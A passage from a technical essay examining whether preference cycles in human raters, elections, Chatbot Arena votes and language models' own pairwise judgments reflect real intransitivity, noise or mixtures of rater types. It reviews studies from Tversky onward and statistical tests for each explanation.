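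A third comparison from the same rater tests that rater's consistency directly. The table shows what a researcher would see if random choosers decided each comparison independently and all other raters made no mistakes.

| | Raters who form a cycle over all three pairs | Of those who choose B over C and C over A, share who choose A over B | Raters who change their A–B answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
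| Original population | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Alternative population | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly cyclic population | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Random choosers | 28.5% | 60% | 48% |

Complete triples let a researcher distinguish the consistent populations from the cyclic one, even though all of them have the same pooled percentages. The triples can also show how each consistent rater ranks the options, so the researcher could tell the original population from the alternative.

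However, a few cycles within raters are weak evidence of cyclic preferences. Someone who flips a coin for each pair among three items forms a cycle in two of the eight possible outcomes, or 25% of the time. Even people with a definite reward function form cycles if their choices are noisy. In the earlier example of an emphatic minority and a mild majority, where both types follow the Bradley-Terry model, about 21% of complete triples would be cycles.

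The direction of the cycles is more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds around a cycle add up to zero. If p, q and r are the chances that a rater prefers each option to the next in the cycle, then pqr = (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r), so the rater is equally likely to form the cycle in either direction. This is also true of a mixture of such raters, and their total rate of cycles can't exceed 25%. The random choosers in the table break both rules, because 23.1% of their triples follow the majority cycle and only 5.4% follow its reverse, a total of 28.5%. A large imbalance would therefore be evidence against a mixture of Bradley-Terry types, provided that raters judge the pairs independently.

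Repeating a comparison shows whether a preference lasts. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* derives an exact measure from this. Code a choice as +1 if the rater picks A and −1 if they pick B, and let τ be the variance in raters' average choices. Then:

disagreement between two raters − disagreement between one rater's two answers = τ / 2

In the original population, two raters disagree about A and B 48% of the time, while no rater changes their own answer when asked again. The difference is 48 percentage points, so τ is 0.96 and all the disagreement comes from lasting differences between raters. For the random choosers, both rates are 48% and τ is zero. A few repeats are enough to tell such extreme cases apart, because the chance that ten random choosers would all repeat their A–B answers is about 0.1%.

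Repeated judgments identify lasting disagreement, but only an option to abstain identifies raters who have no preference and pick at random when forced to choose. In the paper's simulations, the two kinds of data together were enough to decide whether to average disagreement away, personalise the model or ask for more information, but neither was enough alone.

The formula works on one pair at a time, and raters in the mostly cyclic population repeat their answers as reliably as transitive raters do. Repeats measure noise and complete triples measure intransitivity, so the two tests complement each other. Repeats also require that a rater's two answers be independent given their lasting preferences. A rater who remembers their earlier answer may repeat it to appear consistent, which would make a passing whim look like a lasting preference.

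How quickly a person's preferences change also complicates these tests. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts two models of a person's choices. Regenwetter and colleagues assume that the person draws a new ranking for every choice, while Birnbaum and Gutierrez assume that the person keeps one set of true preferences throughout a block of trials. Someone who drew a new ranking from the original population's rankings for every comparison would behave exactly like the random choosers in the table, forming cycles 28.5% of the time even though every ranking they drew was strict.

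Whether to call this person consistent is partly a matter of definition, but either way, the person's past choices would not help a developer predict the next one, so there would be no stable type to learn. If the ranking lasted for a whole session, three comparisons made in that session would agree with one another, and the developer could at least adapt to the person's current preferences.

### Choices among three responses

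When collecting several comparisons per rater is impractical, raters can choose the best of three responses instead. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this helps even if each rater makes only one anonymous choice. Suppose half the raters like a feature, such as length, and the other half dislike it equally strongly. Every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent, so no number of pairwise choices could distinguish the two populations.

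Opposed tastes that cancel out in pairwise comparisons can show up when raters choose among three answers. For example, a long, a medium and a short answer might have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for half the raters and −2, 0 and 2 for the other half. If raters choose by the three-way version of Bradley-Terry, the medium answer wins about 12% of the time and the other two 44% each, because each half usually picks its favorite and neither half's favorite is the medium answer. Indifferent raters would choose each answer a third of the time.

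Three-way choices also resolve the earlier ambiguity. Shown all three responses, the original population would choose A 45% of the time, B 40% and C 15%, while the alternative population would choose A 30% of the time, B 40% and C 30%. For three responses and consistent raters, these first-choice shares and the pairwise percentages together determine the share of raters who hold each of the six possible rankings. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for two types of rater whose choices are noisy. If the share of each type is known, choices among two and three responses usually determine both types' preferences over three responses.

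Chidambaram and colleagues restate a more general theorem from economics, which Fox and colleagues published in 2012. In the theorem, a rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, and the weights vary from person to person. Given unlimited raters, choices among three or more responses determine the whole distribution of weights if the responses vary enough along every feature, raters' tastes are unrelated to the responses they see, and extreme tastes are sufficiently rare.

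Without known features, three-way choices may not be enough. Suppose half the raters in one population rank A > B > C > D and half rank B > A > D > C, while in another population half rank A > B > D > C and half rank B > A > C > D. In both, raters split evenly over A and B and over C and D. The populations differ only in whether those who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and no question about three responses can reveal this. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) also presents two mixtures that three-way comparisons cannot separate. Linking several choices by the same rater would distinguish the two populations here.

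In practice, three-way choices have improved predictions only modestly. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, and gave each user one choice between phrases. With three options, their method predicted 58.4% of choices for each of the opposed personalities, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% with two options. Accuracy for the third personality fell slightly, from 65.1% with two options to 63.4% with three. Models trained with the true labels scored between 71% and 77%. Part of the gain may come from the fact that a choice among three options contains more information than a choice between two.

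More importantly, the theorem assumes that every rater has a reward function, so it identifies types only if they exist. Suppose that cyclic raters pick at random when shown all three responses. The mostly cyclic population would then choose A 33.3% of the time, B 38.3% and C 28.3%. These figures exactly fit a population of consistent raters in which 31.7% rank A > B > C, 26.7% rank B > C > A, 26.7% rank C > A > B, and the other 15% are spread over the remaining rankings. A researcher with only anonymous choices could not tell that 85% of the raters were cyclic.

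### When strong stochastic transitivity fails

Some researchers test for strong stochastic transitivity rather than for outright cycles. This property requires that if majorities prefer A to B and B to C, the majority for A over C is at least as large as the larger of those two. Chawla and colleagues measure how far each set of three options falls short of this requirement and average the shortfalls. Because some shortfall will occur by chance, they check whether the average is larger than in choices simulated from a single-score model. The simulation doesn't assume a particular curve relating score gaps to choice probabilities. A larger shortfall is evidence against one score per option with independent, identically distributed noise. Chawla and colleagues found larger shortfalls in nearly all the language models they tested, and propose that each language model contains several internally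 consistent orderings.

But unequal noise can cause the same failure. Suppose one person gives A an average score of 1.1, B 1.0 and C 0. The scores of A and C vary between readings, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, while B's score never changes. The person prefers A to B 54% of the time, B to C 84% of the time and A to C 78% of the time. Strong transitivity would require the person to prefer A to C at least 84% of the time. Yet this example has only one type of rater and no cycle, and the average scores rank the responses correctly.

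Moderate transitivity, a weaker condition defined in *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023), can help narrow down the cause. It requires only that the third probability exceed the smaller of the other two. The example meets this condition, since 78% is well above 54%. Independent normal noise can never bring the third probability below the smaller of the other two, however unequal its spread, so a clear failure would rule out such noise as the explanation. It still wouldn't show that the raters fall into types.

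Preferences can also have a cyclic part without forming a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) splits preferences into a ranking and a cycle, much as the hybrid reward model does. If the ranking favours A over B by α, B over C by α, and A over C by 2α, adding a cycle of strength β raises the first two margins and lowers the third.

| Size of the ranking part | Result |
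|---|---|
| α at least 2β | Strong transitivity holds |
| α between β/2 and 2β | Strong transitivity fails, but A still ranks over B over C |
| α below β/2 | The preferences form a cycle |

If the margins are log-odds and α = β = 1, raters prefer A to B and B to C each 88% of the time, but A to C only 73% of the time. Strong transitivity fails by 15 percentage points, but a single score could still rank the responses correctly.

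Better statistical tests do not remove this ambiguity. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) proposes tests for data in which raters also report how strongly they prefer one option. For a fixed number of options, these tests detect cyclic patterns much more reliably than the classical Kendall–Smith test. They can show that a single-score model is wrong, but not whether disagreement, shifting criteria or unequal noise made it wrong. Chawla and colleagues themselves list comparison on several dimensions and correlated noise as alternatives to aggregation.

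They next fit a mixture of Bradley-Terry types to the pooled choices. With many options, this can work better than the earlier examples suggest. Fifty options give 1,225 pairwise percentages, while four types need only about 200 scores, so the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve can help separate the types. In simulations, their procedure recovered up to four types well but did worse with five. However, they generated the simulated data from the same mixture model, so the simulations don't show whether the procedure would report types when there are none.

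If a mixture predicts pooled choices better, that is also limited evidence for types, because the mixture has more scores to adjust and could be fitting unequal noise or shifting criteria. A stricter test is whether a rater's earlier choices improve predictions of that rater's later ones. In the original population, anyone who chooses B over C and C over A will choose B over A, although 60% of all raters prefer A to B. A mixture that learned the right types would predict B for these raters, while a model of random choosers would still predict A.

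## Whether individual people have cyclic preferences

Psychologists and economists have looked for cycles in individual people's choices since the 1950s, mostly by asking them to choose between simple gambles. Some people do choose in cycles, but researchers disagree about why. These people may have cyclic preferences, or they may have consistent preferences that change between choices or that they sometimes misreport.

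### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce preference cycles after seven earlier experiments had found no reliable ones. He suspected that people ignore small differences in one attribute but not large ones, like the imagined rater who overlooked one-point differences in accuracy. He designed five gambles to exploit this habit.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
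|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each gamble's prize as a number but its chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so the chances in neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart. Tversky expected people to go by the prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles, and by the chance of winning when choosing between a and e.

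He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates for this pattern and kept the eight who showed it. They came back once a week for five weeks and made each choice 20 times in all, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Six of the eight had a majority cycle, and the table shows two of those six.

| Choice | Participant 1 | Participant 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 75% | 75% |
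| b over c | 85% | 80% |
| c over d | 80% | 95% |
| d over e | 85% | 100% |
| e over a | 85% | 75% |
| Total | 410% | 425% |

One participant explained that he chose the gamble with the higher prize when the difference between the gambles was small, and the one with the better chance of winning when the difference was big. When asked, he said he did not think this could lead to cycles.

Because of the screening, the experiment shows that cycles can occur but not how common they are. In a follow-up with 36 other students, 13 showed the screening pattern with the original gambles. Only six did when Tversky doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, and only eight did when he shrank the gaps between the prizes. If all 36 students had flipped a coin for every choice, about 16% of them, or six students, would be expected to show the pattern, so it was clearly more common than chance only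 with the original gambles.

Tversky's other experiment is closer to rating chatbot responses. Another 36 students chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. He told them that ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Applicants with higher ability scored lower on the other two traits. For the 15 students who passed the screening, he built sets of five applicants based on how large a gap in ability each student tended to ignore. About 31% of their triples were cycles, compared with the 20% he would have expected if their underlying preferences had no majority cycles. None of the students had noticed the cycles.

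### Rankings that change from choice to choice

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that these results don't show cyclic preferences. They imagine a student who keeps offering his adviser a choice of two meeting places. Two thirds of the time, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. She teaches beside one of the three on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and the third on Fridays, and always picks whichever place is nearer. She has a strict ranking every day, but her rankings across the week combine into a cycle, as different voters' rankings do in a Condorcet paradox.

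They therefore test whether each person's percentages could come from a mixture of strict rankings. With five gambles, the triangle inequality is the only condition to check. It implies that the five percentages in the last table can total at most 400%. Participant 1's total is slightly higher, but they found that chance could easily explain the excess. Of Tversky's eight participants, only Participant 3 violated the triangle inequality by a statistically significant margin. Iverson and Falmagne had already corrected Tversky's statistics in 1985 and found that only one of his majority cycles was significant.

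Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 students and no screening. Each student made every choice 20 times for three sets of gambles: Tversky's with updated prizes, a set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. One student had statistically significant violations of the limits, in two of the sets. With 54 tests at the 5% level, two or three such results would not be surprising even if everyone were consistent. Their reanalyses of other researchers' data found no significant violations among five human participants, but four among 12 birds.

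This is good evidence that strong cycles are rare in choices between gambles, but weaker evidence that people's preferences are consistent. Suppose someone always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but picks the wrong option a third of the time. They would make each of these three choices 67% of the time, and the total of 200% would pass the test. The researchers estimate that their test detects violations about 77% of the time, but they calculated this from percentages outside the limits, so the estimate does not cover people with cyclic preferences whose percentages fall within the limits.

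### Consistent preferences with mistakes

A person with a consistent ranking can also fail the test. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) adapts an example from Birnbaum in which someone always ranks X over Y over Z but makes mistakes when choosing. If the mistakes affect 5% of choices between X and Y, 5% between Y and Z, and 25% between X and Z, the person chooses X over Y 95% of the time, Y over Z 95% of the time, and Z over X 25% of the time. These percentages total 215%.

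Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that a person has one fixed set of preferences during a session, which may be cyclic, and makes mistakes at a rate that can differ from pair to pair. Repeating each choice within the session reveals the mistake rate. If someone makes mistakes 10% of the time, for example, they will contradict themselves on about 18% of repeated choices.

| With a 10% mistake rate | Forms a cycle | Repeats the same cycle |
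|---|---|---|
| Consistent person | 9% | 0.7% |
| Cyclic person | 73% | 53% |

A single cycle is therefore weak evidence that a person has cyclic preferences, but the evidence is much stronger if the person repeats the same cycle. Studies that checked for repeated cycles have found little sign of cyclic preferences. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, retested Tversky's gambles. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that neither they nor Regenwetter and colleagues reproduced Tversky's pattern, and its own study found very few people, if any, with truly cyclic preferences. Birnbaum (2010) also found that few people's choices fit any version of the rule Tversky proposed, in which people ignore small differences on the most important attribute.

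These results are strong evidence against the idea that most people choose between gambles by Tversky's rule, but weaker evidence against cycles in general, because a person could have cyclic preferences for some other reason, or only among options that nobody had tested.

### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

The best evidence of individual cycles comes from Butler and Pogrebna's *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2018). They designed ten sets of three lotteries using the mathematics of non-transitive dice and added a control set of the kind economists had used before. A hundred students at the University of Warwick made every pairwise choice twice, and each played one of their chosen lotteries for real money.

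Cycles made up 26.5% of the responses to the ten new sets, compared with 6% for the control. That average doesn't settle whether individuals have cyclic preferences, because someone who drew a new ranking for every choice could form cycles up to a third of the time. But one set produced cycles far more often than that.

| Lottery | Three equally likely prizes | Average prize |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
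| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

Students preferred X to Z 73% of the time, Z to the certain £10 64.5% of the time, and the certain £10 to X 71.5% of the time. Of the 100 students, 59 made cyclic choices in the first round and 60 did in the second. Twenty-six students showed the same cycle in both rounds, while only five showed the same ranking in both.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that Birnbaum argued that changing preferences combined with mistakes could explain these data. That seems plausible for most of the sets, since students repeated rankings more often than cycles, by 244 to 91, across the nine sets not in the table. It is harder to believe for the set in the table. Suppose everyone had a ranking and made independent mistakes on fewer than half their choices. For every cycle a person might repeat by mistake, they would be at least as likely to repeat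 a ranking that differs from it by one choice, so repeated rankings should be at least as common as repeated cycles. If people instead drew a new ranking for every choice, repeated cycles should be at most about as common as repeated rankings. Neither explanation comes close to producing the 26 repeated cycles and five repeated rankings in this set.

However, Butler and Pogrebna knew from a pilot study that this set was unusually likely to produce cycles, because 19 of 27 people had formed one. In a similar set with a few prizes changed, the rate fell to 21%. Cycles may therefore be rare except among a few carefully chosen options.

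The students also ranked all three lotteries together. Only 35.5% of pairwise choices favoured the certain £10 over Z, but 48.5% of the three-way rankings put the certain £10 first. Anyone with a fixed ranking that puts the £10 first would also choose it over Z, so no mixture of fixed rankings can produce these figures. The presence of X must have changed how students compared the £10 with Z. *Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, a reply to Birnbaum, calls this comparison between pairwise and three-way choices a key part of the study and suggests extending his error model to cover it.

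This is awkward for both remedies, mixture reward models and general preference models, because they assume that the preference between two responses doesn't depend on which other responses are available.

### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also use response times to tell cyclic preferences from changing ones. People usually take longer to choose the closer they are to indifferent. If mistakes caused most cycles, most cycles should include at least one slow choice.

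The researchers examined two earlier datasets in which people chose repeatedly between the same pairs of lotteries. They called a pair fast if a participant's average response time for it was below that person's median. In one dataset, participants' majority choices formed about 21% of the possible cycles, and 54% of those cycles contained only fast pairs. In the other, the figures were about 15% and 90%.

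Their formal test is stricter. Let p(A, B) be the share of choices in which a person picks A over B, and let F(A, B)(t) be the share of those choices made within time t. The data reveal a preference for A over B if, for every t:

p(A, B) · F(A, B)(t) ≥ p(B, A) · F(B, A)(t)

In words, whatever deadline the researcher sets, at least as many choices for A as for B must have come in by then.

If the test reports a preference for every pair in a cycle, changing moods can't be the explanation, because each option has a single average utility across a person's moods, and these averages can't form a cycle. Suppose someone has three equally common moods with the rankings of Condorcet's paradox (A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B), and gives their first, second and third choices utilities of 2, 1 and 0. They pick A over B in two moods, each time by a margin of 1, and B over A in the third by a margin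 of 2. They choose A more often, but they choose B faster because the margin is larger. With a short enough deadline, they would make only the choices for B in time, so the test would not report a preference for A.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that a substantial proportion of the cycles in both datasets reflect cyclic preferences. In the most frequent cycles, people make a series of small trades and then one large trade that reverses them. For example, they repeatedly accept a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accept a much worse chance for a much larger prize, which returns them to the option they started with. Tversky described the same kind of inconsistency, although his participants made their small trades in the opposite direction.

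The researchers say that no model of consistent preferences and noise can explain these cycles, however general the noise. But they still assume that the noise averages to zero and that response time depends on strength of preference in the same way throughout. Suppose the person with three moods chooses B in a mood that also slows them down. Then A could lead at every deadline, and the test would indicate a preference that their average utilities do not support.

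The experiments suggest that some people have cyclic preferences over carefully chosen options, and that many apparent cycles come from mistakes or changing preferences. The rates of cyclic preferences may not apply to chatbot responses, because most of the options were gambles that differed in a couple of visible attributes, while two answers to a question can differ in many ways at once.

### One person as a mixture

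A cycle in one person's choices can be consistent with a mixture model. In Regenwetter and colleagues' example, the adviser's choices come from a mixture of three consistent rankings. Her choices do refute the assumption that each rater belongs to a single type, which the expectation-maximisation methods described earlier rely on. Those methods would try to fit one ranking to her whole week of choices, and no single ranking fits.

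A developer could instead assign the types to occasions. If the adviser's choices depend on the day, a model that takes the day as an input can predict all of them. MiCRo does something similar by letting the weights on its reward functions vary with the prompt. But this only helps if the developer can observe what changes the person's preferences. If those preferences vary with an unobserved mood, the developer can fit the mixture but won't know which reward to use for the next response.

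A person's criteria can also be consistent without the person being a mixture of them. Suppose a rater judges three responses on three criteria.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

If the rater picks one criterion at random for each comparison, they choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. A mixture with one type per criterion describes this rater exactly. But if the rater always picks the response that wins on more criteria, they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A every time. No mixture of rankings can produce those probabilities, and neither can a weighted sum of scores on the three criteria, because it gives each response a single score.

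Tversky's theoretical result explains how easily this can happen. In his model, a person compares two options one attribute at a time, converts each difference into an advantage, and adds up the advantages:

A is preferred to B if φ₁(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) + … + φ_n(u_n(A) − u_n(B)) > 0

Here u_i measures how much the person values an option's level of attribute i, and φ_i turns a difference in value into an advantage or disadvantage. If every φ_i is linear, the sum is just the difference between the two options' total scores. Tversky proved that, with three or more attributes, preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if every φ_i is linear. φ_i is nonlinear if the person ignores small differences or gives large differences less than proportional weight.

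Researchers are still debating whether people trade every attribute off against the others when they choose. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares accounts in which they do with accounts in which they don't.

The way a developer presents comparisons could also affect whether a rater's preferences are cyclic. Tversky expected people to score options separately when they see them one at a time, and to compare them attribute by attribute when the display presents one attribute at a time. He compared this to the difference between an election in which each candidate gives a speech and one in which the candidates debate issue by issue. If he was right, a rubric that asks raters to compare two responses on accuracy, then clarity, then tone could produce cycles that rating each response separately would not.

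### Whether to correct a person's cycle

If someone's preferences really are cyclic, a developer has to decide whether to treat the cycle as a mistake. The best-known argument for treating it as one is the money pump. Suppose Participant 1 holds gamble a and would pay five cents to swap any gamble for one they prefer. They pay to exchange a for e, e for d, d for c, c for b, and finally b for a. They now hold the gamble they started with and are 25 cents poorer. Someone could repeat this until the participant ran out of money or refused to continue.

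A chatbot user could lose time in the same way. They might ask for a clearer draft, then a more detailed one, then a shorter one, and end up with the original even though they preferred each draft to the one before it.

Cyclic preferences also let whoever sets the order of the comparisons decide the result. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If they compare two of the options first and then compare the winner with the third, the third always wins.

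People who learn about their own cycles often seem to accept this reasoning. The vast majority of Tversky's participants said that people's preferences are and should be transitive, and he cites evidence that people who see their own cycles tend to revise their choices. One could therefore defend correcting these preferences as what users would want on reflection.

One reply is that a money pump requires somebody to offer the trades. Tversky doubted that his participants were irrational. Careful evaluation takes effort, and ignoring small differences is a good approximation unless somebody designs the options to exploit it, as he had. For example, an employer who knows that test scores are imprecise may sensibly treat nearly equal scores as equal and hire the more experienced candidate.

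Correcting a cycle also requires choosing which preferences to change. Across all ten pairs of gambles, Participant 1 usually preferred the one with the higher chance of winning in three pairs (d over a, e over a and e over b) and the one with the larger prize in the other seven. Reversing those three preferences would produce a consistent ranking by prize, and reversing the other seven would produce a consistent ranking by chance of winning. Neither ranking can be exploited by a money pump, but they put the five gambles in opposite orders. The money pump argument therefore establishes that the set of choices is flawed, but not which choice is wrong.

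Butler and Pogrebna describe a case in which cyclic preferences serve a person better than transitive ones. A broker chooses between two of three portfolios that perform independently, and she earns a bonus if her pick makes more than the alternative.

| Portfolio | Possible returns |
|---|---|
| A | $4m with probability 2/3, $1m with probability 1/3 |
| B | $3m for certain |
| C | $5m with probability 1/3, $2m with probability 2/3 |

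A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 5/9. The broker should therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If she chose A over C to keep her preferences transitive, her chance of the bonus would fall from 5/9 to 4/9.

Defenders of transitivity can answer that the broker's underlying preferences are not cyclic. She wants the best chance of a bonus, and each portfolio's chance depends on its rival. If the bonus went to the best of all three, A would win with probability 4/9, C with 1/3 and B with 2/9, so she would rank them A, C, B. This is a fair answer, but a developer who recorded only her pairwise choices would still see a cycle, and correcting the cycle would cost her money.

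The case for representing cyclic preferences faithfully is weaker when the cycle comes from small trade-offs that add up. Tversky describes a buyer who plans to spend $2,089 on a basic car. The salesman offers power steering, a radio, power brakes and other extras one at a time, and each seems worth its price. The buyer ends up with a $2,593 car, then realises he would rather have the basic model. A system that faithfully represented each of these preferences would help him no more than the salesman did. It would do better to ask whether all the extras together are worth $504 to him.

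Nishimura (2012) proposes a middle course called the transitive core, a rule that takes possibly cyclic preferences and infers from them what makes a person better off. He also applies it to majority preferences, so it could be useful whether the cycle comes from one person or from many.

Showing people their own cycles may not settle whether they really have cyclic preferences, because their answers may be inconsistent too. One of Tversky's participants looked at his choices between college applicants and said he must have made a mistake somewhere. When Tversky explained the rule that could have produced them, the same student called it a reasonable way to choose and said he had probably made some real decisions that way.

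## How often cycles appear in AI preference data, and where they come from

Majority cycles are rare in large elections. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that all but two of 538 American elections in which voters ranked the candidates had a Condorcet winner. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes an election without one. Each of its three candidates beat one rival and lost to the other, and one of those wins was by 11,370 votes to 11,322.

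Survey results are similar. Cycles appeared in 0.7% of 883 three-candidate contests assembled from real ballots, and in 0.4% of contests built from Americans' survey ratings of politicians. If voters ranked three candidates at random, about 8.8% of large elections would have a cycle.

These figures may understate how often preferences over AI responses form cycles. Voters often place candidates on a line from left to right, and majority preferences cannot form a cycle if everyone prefers the candidate closer to their own position on that line. Chatbot responses can differ in accuracy, length and tone at once, so a single line may not capture how people compare them.

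Small groups of voters produce more cycles. *BallotRank* also covers 22,309 polls from a free online voting service. Only 74% of them had a Condorcet winner, although some of the others may have had ties rather than cycles. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, had earlier found cycles in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300. Larger polls may differ in other ways, but this decline is consistent with most of the cycles coming from having too few voters. If people voted at random, cycles would become more common with more voters, and the chance of a cycle over three options would rise from 5.6% with three voters to 8.8% with very many.

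### Designers judging images

Preference datasets for AI usually have only a few raters per item, so researchers need to compare the number of cycles they find with the number a small panel would produce by chance. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch et al., 2026) makes this comparison for AI-generated graphic design. Two groups of five professional designers judged posters, logos and similar images from four image-generating models on nine criteria, such as colour harmony and typography, with 80 prompts per criterion. Each designer compared all six pairs of images for a prompt, and the researchers converted the answers into a ranking. They then checked whether the majority preferences of the five designers formed a cycle over any three of the four images.

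For comparison, the researchers repeatedly drew five people and four items from three other datasets. One contains rankings of ten kinds of sushi by about 5,000 people, another contains film ratings, and the third contains rankings of photo-style AI images.

| Data | Share of cases with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| Random rankings | 21.1% |
| Designers, highest of the nine criteria | 15.0% |
| Films (MovieLens) | 14.6% |
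| Sushi | 10.7% |
| Designers, lowest of the nine criteria | 6.2% |
| Photo-style AI images (HPSv2 test set) | 6.0% |

Across all nine criteria, the designers' majorities formed a cycle for 84 of 720 prompts, or 11.7%. That is about half the random rate, although only four criteria were significantly below it on their own.

Zhu and colleagues argue that a weak ranking shared by all the designers would lower the cycle rate below the random rate of 21.1%, while factions with incompatible rankings would raise it above that. Since no criterion exceeded the random rate, they reject the faction explanation and recommend a single reward over a mixture. If they are right, the observed cycles come from noise in small panels, and a large enough panel of designers would show none.

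However, the test can miss factions. If the designers belonged to two camps, each with its own strict ranking, the larger camp would decide every pairwise comparison and there would be no cycles. The researchers also measured how closely pairs of designers agreed, which would expose two camps with opposite rankings but might miss two whose rankings partly agree.

The average cycle rate can also be low when raters split into factions on only some prompts. A panel of five drawn from the population of four rankings would show that population's cycle about 19% of the time, compared with 7% for random raters judging three responses. But if only a quarter of prompts had such a population, and raters agreed on the rest, the overall rate would be below 5%. The low rates in *TASTE* are therefore good evidence that designers share some standards, but weaker evidence that they have no lasting differences.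 In one group, the same designer was in the pair that disagreed most on each of the five criteria.

The researchers found no cycles within any one designer's choices. Someone who flipped a coin for each of the six comparisons would form at least one cycle 62.5% of the time, so the designers were not choosing at random. But the designers kept making comparisons until their ranking was settled, which may have let them remove contradictions. The majority analysis used each designer's final ranking, so every majority cycle came from combining rankings that were individually consistent.

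### Votes between chatbots

The largest human dataset comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous language models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models and found that giving each model a single score does not fit the votes. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the decisive votes between them, but the two models' results against other opponents implied only 60.3%.

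The gap was widest for two versions of the same model, where the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted. That would turn a predicted 70% chance of winning into 76%. Bakshi and colleagues explain that near-copies share most of their quirks, so the vote depends on the few details that differ. In statistical terms, the noise in their scores is correlated.

This pattern violates the Bradley-Terry model but doesn't create cycles, because multiplying the log-odds by 1.37 makes a majority larger without changing which model it favours. The researchers also report that models able to represent cycles, including the general preference model of Zhang and colleagues, predicted held-out votes almost no better than single scores did.

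This is strong evidence that cycles are unimportant for ranking the models in Chatbot Arena. It is weaker evidence about cycles among individual responses, because the votes for each pair of models come from many different prompts. A cycle among three responses to one prompt could disappear when votes are pooled across prompts.

### Several orderings inside one language model

Chawla and colleagues looked for inconsistency within individual language models. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the city with more people, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

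Their test for a single noisy ordering, described earlier, looks for failures of strong stochastic transitivity. Some of the failures were cycles. In one, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The failures remained in separate analyses of each wording and order, so differences in wording or order can't be the whole explanation. Their size varied greatly. The average shortfall exceeded what a single ordering would produce by 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas, but by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With this many repeated choices, even a trivial departure from a single ordering can be statistically significant.

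They then fitted a mixture in which a language model draws one of up to five orderings, called components, for each comparison. Under component k, the chance of choosing A over B is:

P_k(A ≻ B) = α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) · σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B))

Here α_k is the chance of choosing at random. The researchers added it because language models often refuse to choose in difficult moral dilemmas and may say they are picking randomly. The rest is the Bradley-Terry model with a separate set of scores for each component.

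The table shows the effective number of components, which gives less weight to rare ones. It is 1 if one component accounts for every choice and 2 if two components account for half each. An asterisk marks results where the fitting procedure did not converge well.

| | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
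| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |
| Human raters | 2.6 | | | |

Of the 28 combinations of model and task, 19 clearly have more than one component. The other nine are a problem for the theory because they also failed the test for a single ordering. For example, Gemma 3 12B's shortfall on half-lives was about 4 percentage points larger than a single ordering would produce, but the fitted mixture had only one component, so something other than a mixture of orderings must explain the failure.

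To check for overfitting, Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the choices in each group from the other four. In most cases, the mixture matched or beat both the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and a single ordering with random choices. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. The researchers say the last two tasks had close to one component, but the table shows several for many of the models, and the extra components seem to have added little.

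### What the components could be

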